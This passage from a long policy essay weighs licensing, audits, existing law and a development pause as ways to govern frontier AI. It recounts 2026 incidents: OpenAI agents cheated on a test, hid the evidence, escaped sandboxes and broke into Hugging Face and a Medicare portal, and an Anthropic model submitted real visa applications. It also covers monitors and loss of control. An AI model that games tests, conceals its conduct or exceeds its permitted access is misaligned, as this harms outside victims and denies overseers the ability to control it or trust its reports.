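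Supporters reply by proposing precautions from other industries. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* cites a list from Wills that includes moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and examining the same issue across several companies at once. These would help, but rotation would lose some of the detailed knowledge that dedicated teams are meant to build, and a long wait would deter engineers the regulator needs to recruit.

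Supporters have a stronger case when they compare public inspectors with private ones. Mint's *AI oversight* points out that a state-backed body such as the UK AI Security Institute has no commercial conflict of interest, whereas a private evaluator may depend on the developer for its next contract. Public inspectors can still become too sympathetic to a company, as the delay at Davis-Besse suggests.

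### Protection for incumbents

When Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI supported licensing, opponents suspected self-interest. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* argued that compliance costs would hinder competition and help China catch up. Amuse on X argues that the rules must be ones a new lab can understand, budget for and meet before its money runs out.

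High thresholds solve much of this problem by exempting small developers, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. These measures do less for a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost of a licence just as it began to compete with the leaders. A state might still accept that disadvantage to challengers, since a new company's agent can be as dangerous as an established company's.

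The leading companies' recent lobbying does not fit the objection very well. OpenAI's lobbyists are backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill under which licensed private bodies would assess the largest developers, and Anthropic's draft bill also relies on outside evaluators. If government licensing were the best protection for incumbents, one would expect these companies to ask for it. They may have decided that private assessment protects them just as well, or that it leaves them more freedom.

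### The danger of giving the state this power

A government that could examine every frontier model and block its release would have great power over companies, and perhaps over political opponents too. In 2026 the Trump administration used some of that power without a licensing law. An executive order of 2 June said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them. LawAI had earlier listed export controls among the existing powers that could partly substitute for a licensing regime. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed.

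The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration would not publish its framework for reviewing models. A president could therefore secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's that his family had invested in, or give one political party early access. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* also describes the arrangement as involuntary licensing. Political pressure could also affect the examiners. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, reported in November that officials at the small government centre that tests AI models had been asked to report informally to the White House, and that critics feared this might alter or mute their findings.

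One reply is that keeping power from the state leaves it with a few companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, argues that AI is already moving economic and political power away from governments. That is a good reason not to leave the companies unchecked, but governments have police and armies, so their power needs limits too. The better reply is that the administration blocked a model in June without a licensing law, and a well-drafted law could restrict what it may do next time.

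The Center for American Progress proposes that restrictions be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The Wharton professors would have the Senate confirm the regulator's leaders and protect its expert staff from day-to-day political pressure. The Common Dreams essay argues that no administration should be able to use a licence to extract favours, including unrestricted military access to models.

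Anthropic's draft bill is stricter. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and only a federal judge in Washington could order it. The judge would need to find a near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This would make political misuse difficult, but it would also prevent officials from halting a model over smaller dangers. Anthropic would also be subject to the threshold it proposed.

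Limiting what inspectors may keep would restrain the state without raising the threshold for action. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that inspectors examine a model's parameters at the developer's offices and never take a copy. The essay proposes this to prevent theft, but it would also make it harder for the government to run the model for its own purposes.

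## The view that governments should supervise independent auditors

Other people accept that somebody must inspect the frontier developers but doubt that civil servants can do it. The few specialists who could judge a frontier model mostly work for the developers, which can pay them more than any government can. These people think the state should set the results it wants, approve private auditors who can check for them, and supervise the auditors. Officials would also have less direct power over any one company, which partly addresses the fear of political misuse.

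Auditing AI companies requires specialists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also lies in a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An auditor therefore has to follow a model through training and internal deployment. Apollo tests models for deception and hopes to be hired for such work, but its point about timing holds regardless of who employs the auditors. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire some of these specialists itself.

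### How a regulatory market works

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed the best-known version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In one of their examples, an attacker might fool the AI in commercial drones. The government would set an outcome, such as a limit on how often these attacks may succeed. Private regulators, either businesses or non-profits, would apply for a licence by showing they could achieve that outcome, and the government would license several.

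Every drone company would then have to choose and pay one of the licensed regulators. That regulator would supervise the company directly, using its own methods, which might include special hardware, risk assessment software or a complaints procedure. The government would check whether the companies under each regulator were meeting the target. It could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose companies fell short, and those companies would have to find another regulator.

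The regulators would compete on price and convenience, but the government would set how well they must achieve the public goal. Without that requirement, a lax regulator would attract the most customers, so the scheme depends on the government noticing when a regulator fails to meet it.

Officials would find it much harder to count the control incidents of frontier models than to count drone crashes, since even OpenAI was slow to find the Medicare breach. Counting known incidents would also penalise the auditor that searched hardest. A better target might be one that officials can test, such as the share of planted misbehaviour that a developer's monitors catch.

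The market would also be tiny, because there are only three to six American frontier developers. An auditor that lost one client might lose a quarter of its income, and a government that revoked an auditor's licence might leave a developer with no qualified auditor. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark concede that their model will not work in all circumstances. They also point out that private regulators have an advantage over national inspectorates because they need not coordinate globally.

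### Illinois, California and the White House

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026).

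The auditor's job is narrower than that of Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. Each developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it. The act lists what a framework must address, including cybersecurity and the risks of internal use, but a company with an undemanding framework could still pass. Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI* reports that the state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation and that individuals cannot sue. A $3 million penalty is small for a company of Anthropic's size.

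California has chosen to regulate the auditors. According to CIO Dive, Senate Bill 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. A California Assembly analysis written before SB 813 passed defines a verification organisation as an auditor that a state agency has designated for its expertise. It might check a model against state law or against an "advanced safety standard". Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor.

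The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber argued that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging auditors, so a registry would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". Standards are scarce, but that is also a reason to start a registry, because a state without a record of auditors cannot easily learn which ones do poor work.

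President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It also promises that a board committee will receive everyone's reports and see that problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

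In Illinois and under the accord, the developer chooses its own auditor. In California the developer would also choose, though the state would identify the auditors it trusts. Illinois is the most likely of the three to guarantee auditors access, because its audit provisions cover both access and reporting, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*. Under the accord, auditors get only the access the company agrees to, and the company need not show the findings to officials or the public. Illinois officials will at least receive incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal use directly from developers.

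The consequences of failure also differ. A developer that breaks the Illinois law risks a fine, while one that ignores its auditor under the accord answers only to its own board. According to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a March draft of the bill provided for reports of misconduct by auditors. None of the three schemes licenses developers, so none can revoke a developer's licence after a failed audit. The FRONTIER Act, which uses licensed private assessors, comes closer to a regulatory market.

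### The September pledges

The companies have promised more than the accord requires. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working within a developer's offices and systems. They would have access similar to an employee's and could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

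Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked that evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings.

The companies were less generous in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic then announced METR's access on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November. The main terms that the two companies and their evaluators have described are these:

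| Host and evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of internal risk teams; no customer data or model architecture | No company veto; METR can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Company approval needed |
| OpenAI, METR | Training, testing and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Company may redact confidential information |
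| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people for four months; conversations mainly with pre-approved staff | Facts from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks with selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Company may redact; no results on internal-only models |

A fourth assessor at OpenAI, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this arrangement to contract work.

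Anthropic has largely kept its promise on access in METR's case, but it gives its other evaluators much less access, and it heavily redacted METR's published report. OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

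The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is particularly serious because one of those models did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Transluce can examine at least one such model and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Governments and the public, however, will see only its findings on released models.

Some of OpenAI's terms are still useful. Apollo will test four claims that are specific enough to be disproved, including that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers' control and that OpenAI could detect reasoning behind such subversion. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group can also explain its working conditions and limits publicly, so readers will know which questions it could not answer.

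### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation is the hardest case for this view. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let people in the industry certify that aircraft meet its rules. From 2009 it delegated much of this work to a unit inside Boeing. Boeing chose, paid and managed the unit's engineers, who acted on the FAA's behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and each activation relied on a single sensor. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the increase. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

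By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding unit members said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

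Defenders of private auditing can fairly reply that Boeing was certifying itself. An independent firm's auditors would not have depended on Boeing's managers for promotion, and the closest parallel to Boeing's arrangement in the White House Accord is the internal team. Defenders can also cite the FAA's acting head, who told the Senate in 2019 that taking back the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. They can add that flying had become very safe under delegation.

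However, independence would not have fixed the FAA's other weakness. The agency learned of changes from the company and had too few experts to find them itself. An outside auditor could miss the same kind of change if the developer decided what the auditor saw. A government that delegates audits because it lacks experts may also lack the experts to supervise the auditors.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each member of such units and barred managers from interfering with them. Manufacturers had to disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA had to check certain assumptions behind critical features before delegating the work. These safeguards address much of what went wrong, but in 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing could still retaliate against unit members through their pay and their ranking for temporary layoffs.

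The new AI schemes contain only some of these safeguards. California's registry could let the state screen auditors. OpenAI, by contrast, screens its own auditors and must approve each member of Transluce's team, citing security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Illinois requires a report before a developer releases a substantially modified model, which helps with changes like Boeing's. But its audits are annual, and developers replace their models more often than that.

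Illinois also protects whistleblowers and requires confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The accord contains no such protection. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Auditors depend on such people to learn where to look, so whistleblowers need protection whichever account of the dismissals is right.

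### Payment and access

An auditor has a reason to please a client it could lose. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, a year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the same concern. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. This seems to conflict with the evaluators' condition that auditors have no other significant business with the developer.

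Auditors can reduce their financial dependence on developers by refusing payment. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for their pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. But OpenAI can still decline to renew Transluce's access, and an evaluator without access to the leading developers' systems can do little evaluation. Reliance on donations also limits how many auditors there can be.

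Legal duties help more. From 2028, a developer covered by the Illinois law must have an auditor, though it may be able to replace one that criticizes it. A state could also require developers to explain publicly why they dismissed an auditor, as American listed companies must already do when they change accountants.

A stronger remedy is for the state to assign the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired the auditor who measured its pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported readings just under the legal limit. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit,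 and the plants cut their pollution.

Officials would find it harder to repeat a judgement about an AI model than a measurement of smoke, but they could still collect a fee from each developer and assign its auditor. Developers could then no longer choose their auditors, and Hadfield and Clark rely on that choice to make private regulators compete for business. There may be little competition to lose, though, because there are only a few frontier developers and not many more qualified auditors.

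## The view that existing law and institutions can cope

Licensing and state-supervised auditing would both give frontier AI its own legal regime. A third group thinks that courts, existing agencies and ordinary security practice can deal with AI agents with some adaptation, and that a special regime would mostly add cost and concentrate power. The group includes the Trump administration, which now uses the term "superintelligence" for AI in general, and academics who doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea.

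### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest account of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think that people can stay in charge of it and that its effects will take decades to spread. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

People who hold this view distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. A model's abilities can improve sharply within months, but a hospital that wants to use it must still test it, retrain staff and reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around the motors, which took decades. If AI spreads in the same way, courts and legislators will have time to learn from small failures.

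Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system need not share human values perfectly to stay under control. Engineers already build safe systems from parts they do not trust by putting several safeguards around those parts. If the agent in the Lyon shop misbehaved, it would still have to get past its access restrictions and any separate software that checks for unusual payments.

In their main policy argument, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning licences, export controls and limits on open-weight models that keep powerful AI in a few hands. They object because such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and because they leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose failures would affect the whole of society. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a model used to write a persuasive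 email often lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters and browsers are better places to stop fraud. They also include incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers in resilience.

The incidents of 2026 support much of this. OpenAI's dismissal of an alert and its poor internal communication were familiar failures of security management. A better-defended Medicare portal could have kept out human hackers as well as OpenAI's agent, whereas licensing OpenAI would not have stopped the hackers. AI can also help defend systems. In October, Australian officials took down and urgently patched several government websites after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

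Slow adoption is less reassuring because all three incidents happened during tests or internal work, and an internal agent with internet access can reach outsiders who have not adopted the technology. Layered control works best when the failure of one layer does not weaken the others, but agents that gain administrator control, as OpenAI's did, may be able to disable several layers at once.

Defenders also have less time than they used to. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a software vulnerability and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, HeadTopics reports. Even if those figures are inexact, a resilient government has to repair its systems much faster than Services Australia did.

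### The Super Intelligence Force

The US administration reaches a similar conclusion. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC on 30 September that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, the Department of Justice and other agencies could already address harms from AI. According to Asianet Newsable, he also rejected a pause in development, arguing that other countries would continue while the United States backed away.

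Clayton compared the task to promoting both aviation and safety, and to his own work as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which encourages investment while protecting investors. Both comparisons help his opponents, because neither industry relied on general consumer law. The United States certifies aircraft and licenses pilots, and it created a dedicated agency for securities after the crash of 1929.

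Four days later President Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and how they could respond better, including by using their existing powers.

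The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day review that should end around 12 February 2027. It also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

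By then the task force had dealt with a control incident. An Anthropic model under test was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, but officials did not process any of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported the incident itself. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". It assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, to design a reporting process.

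On 16 October the federal bodies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling such incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices include preserving evidence, checking that containment works before restarting agents, and notifying the government. They are meant mainly for organisations that train or test agents, so they cover models that never go on sale. The advice on restarting would have applied to OpenAI's early resumption of its cyber tests in July.

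However, the practices are voluntary, and the task force's demand for immediate disclosure is not legally binding. Developers still have reason to comply, since the same administration used export controls in June to withdraw two Anthropic models. But that incentive depends on how officials choose to use their powers, which can change with the president's mood or a company's political standing.

The practices concern actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, and those are the cases that computer-crime law handles worst.

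### Who broke the law at the Medicare portal?

A person who bypassed the portal's restrictions and took non-public files would probably have committed a crime. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally caused unauthorised access to restricted data and knew that it was unauthorised. OpenAI and its employees can be defendants, but the agent cannot, because the law does not treat software as a person.

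Causation would be the easier part to prove. Conduct counts as causing access if it contributes substantially to that access, and OpenAI's staff gave the agent its task and the means to carry it out. But they had asked it only to do research, and on the published facts nobody at the company meant it to break in, or knew before August that it had done so.

A prosecutor might look for intention in the company as a whole. Australian law can attribute fault to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. By late May an OpenAI team knew that agents in training had got around limits on internet access, and in June the company was still running internal agents without the usual safeguards. This is evidence of carelessness, but a court would probably want more before concluding that OpenAI tolerated break-ins at government websites.

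American law has the same difficulty. The main computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. According to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq, courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness requires that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's poor internal communication does not meet that test, though a developer that deleted its logs to avoid finding break-ins might meet it. The advisory also says there have been no criminal cases under the Act about autonomous hacking by AI agents.

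The Act also allows civil claims, and one involves an agent. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser that entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts using credentials the customers had supplied. Comet continued to access the accounts after Amazon had explicitly withdrawn permission. A court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal.

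The case suggests that judges can apply old rules on computer access without asking whether a human approved each step. It helps less with the Medicare breach, because Perplexity had built Comet to enter Amazon accounts and Amazon had objected, whereas OpenAI had not built anything to enter the Medicare portal and Services Australia could not object because it had not noticed the visit. The Act is even less useful against careless design, since it expressly excludes civil claims for negligent software design.

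An ordinary negligence claim would avoid the problem of intention. Services Australia would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused it damage. The evidence that OpenAI failed to take reasonable precautions looks fairly strong, given what it knew in May. The duty is less certain, because courts are cautious about making one party pay for another's purely financial losses. Damage is the weakest part of the claim. The agent took aggregate statistics and file names, and the agency would have had to repair the portal's weakness anyway. Hugging Face, which had to investigate a large intrusion and replace credentials, could show a clearer loss.

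Product liability, one of Clayton's examples, does not fit this case. It generally lets people recover compensation for injury or property damage from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Australian consumer law treats software as goods, so an AI product could qualify, but OpenAI was using the Medicare agent for internal work and had not supplied it to anyone. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and some losses of data. But it compensates only individuals, so a government agency in Services Australia's position could not use it.

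Strict liability makes a party pay for harm from an activity even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Australia's High Court absorbed the country's main equivalent into negligence in 1994. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that courts or legislatures should extend strict liability to the development of advanced AI. Claimants would then not have to argue about whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions or had sold anything. They would still have recovered little or nothing for the Medicare breach, because strict liability compensates only those who have suffered a loss.

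### What the authorities have concluded

Australia has not ruled on whether anyone broke the law. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the breach raised questions about this, and ITPro reported that a task force would consider whether an offence had occurred. In November the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not received a formal report of a crime or started an investigation. They saw "no identified need" for further action at that stage.

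HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, a stronger claim than the police made. The lack of an investigation does not settle whether the agent broke the law. The victim, a government agency, could have made the formal report. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

The government's plans suggest it finds the present law inadequate. The rapid review recommended considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm. The offence would cover a company that was responsible for developing a model that behaved harmfully and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone intended a break-in. Australia already uses a similar approach to foreign bribery, where a company can be guilty of an associate's bribe unless it had adequate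 procedures to prevent one.

Such an offence could be a modest adaptation of existing law, but two parts of the proposal need more work. As described, the offence applies to the company that developed the model, so it might miss an operator that ran someone else's model carelessly. It also requires harmful conduct, and Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, so Parliament would have to decide whether entering a government system is harmful in itself.

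After having to deal with a real breach, Australia also plans to go well beyond adapting existing law and institutions. Its proposed AI safety regulator would oversee security controls during development as well as use, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The regulator could penalise a company that refused independent checks of its models.

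American authorities have not answered the question either. The Federal Trade Commission and California have begun investigating AI developers. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases and write guidance on prosecuting them. But its founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, concentrates on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal groups and companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, where a human usually intends the crime. The planned guidance might also cover agents that act without instruction, and prosecutors could use it to explain when a developer's carelessness becomes wilful blindness.

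### Harm that nobody detects or pays for

Liability can make companies careful even if few cases reach court, because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. The main objection is that this works only when someone can detect the harm, trace it to the company and put a price on it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that liability has limits, including the difficulty of proving what caused a harm.

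If a breach causes $10 million of harm and the company has a one-in-five chance of having to pay for it, the company expects to pay $2 million, so it has a financial reason to spend only that much on preventing the harm. A court could correct this by dividing damages by the probability that the company has to pay, which would make the award $50 million in the one case out of five that succeeds.

For the Medicare breach, $p$ was low because only OpenAI's own search of its records revealed the breach. Multiplying the damages would hardly have helped, since the compensable loss was close to zero. A disaster, by contrast, could cost more than the company owns, and claimants could not recover the difference. Weil proposes higher punitive damages in smaller cases where a company's conduct also risked an uninsurable disaster. This could deter some recklessness, but it still requires a claimant with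 a loss and a court that can estimate how likely the disaster was, even though it did not happen.

Supporters of existing law can reply that compulsory insurance would make developers pay before a disaster. An insurer that expected to cover a large loss could inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for poor ones, without having to prove that anyone intended harm. But an insurer covers losses for which its customer is legally liable, so premiums would not reflect harms like the Medicare breach if no law made OpenAI pay for them. Insurers would also struggle to set prices without a record of past incidents.

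Disclosure duties could provide that record. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same facts. Reports would help victims identify the company responsible and let insurers compare developers. OpenAI and Anthropic currently decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about a breach by their agents. Both companies acknowledged this to its parliament in October and said they would welcome a law requiring disclosure.

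Such a duty would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's version of this view, which already includes incident reporting. The American version would have to change more to include it, because the Super Intelligence Force has so far relied on warnings and voluntary practices. A government may want inspections even with reporting and insurance. Congress has required American nuclear operators to carry liability insurance since 1957, and federal inspectors still work at their plants.

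## The view that development must be limited until control is possible

People who favour licences, audits or existing law disagree about who should correct a dangerous AI system, but they all assume that somebody still can. A fourth group doubts this for the most capable systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can improvise oversight of a sufficiently capable autonomous system once it exists.
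2. Nobody knows of a method of control that would work on such a system.
3. A mistake with such a system could be irreversible.
4. The state's effective decision is therefore whether developers build such systems, and how fast.

OpenAI's response last summer supports the claim about improvisation. The company took two months to understand what its agents' message board meant, and those agents were much weaker than the systems this argument is about. The claim that no method works is harder to establish, because nobody can test a method on a system that does not exist. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts the burden of proof on the developers. He asked them in November, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

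Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. It also requires that states can enforce a limit, and that people would use the extra time to find a method of control.

### The UN panel's assessment

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first brief, about the attack on Hugging Face. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of AI if three conditions were met: "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

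At OpenAI, the misaligned goal was to cheat on a test and hide the evidence. The agents were capable hackers, and gaps in their sandboxes let them reach the internet. In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel says that better models may not solve the problem, because a more competent system makes fewer random mistakes but pursues a bad objective more effectively.

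The UN panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or stop it. OpenAI did eventually stop its agents, so the episode meets that definition only in part. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. It names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but is more concerned that the way developers now train agents can give them goals of their own and lead them to knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. The panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will still work against agents that understand and can plan around them. Its role is to inform policy without prescribing it, and in its announcement it asks for better safeguards but does not propose a halt.

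Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assessed. These ties matter little for the facts of the attack, because OpenAI and METR had already published them, but they matter more for the panel's judgement about future systems, which outsiders cannot check in the same way.

### Those who want a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories soon afterwards.

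The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty to put such a ban into effect. Under it, the United States, China and other states would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, put large groups of AI chips under monitoring, and restrict research that could make the cap useless. By outside estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times that much compute to train. The treaty would therefore prevent developers from training anything like today's frontier models again.

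Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a higher cap of $10^{27}$ operations in *Keep the Future Human*. The US government would first ask every company based in the country, doing business there or using American chips not to start training runs above the cap. It would also require companies to register runs above $10^{25}$ operations. It would press other countries to do the same, warning that it might lift its own pause if they refused. The United States, China and the other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers offered very strong guarantees of safety.

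Aguirre also wants to prevent models from running faster than $10^{20}$ operations a second. He would still allow systems that are highly capable in a narrow field, or general but not very autonomous, and thinks these could provide most of what people want from AI.

### Those who want a slower pace

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its only request is that the US government support international work on technical and governance methods that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want the ability to slow down later and are not asking anyone to do so now. They say competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, according to the text quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation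 accelerates*.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examine the letter's reasoning in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They find its warnings serious enough to justify preparing now, as long as governments choose steps that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

Dario Amodei asked for more in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wants governments to do three things:

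- require every frontier company to host embedded evaluators;
- help companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress;
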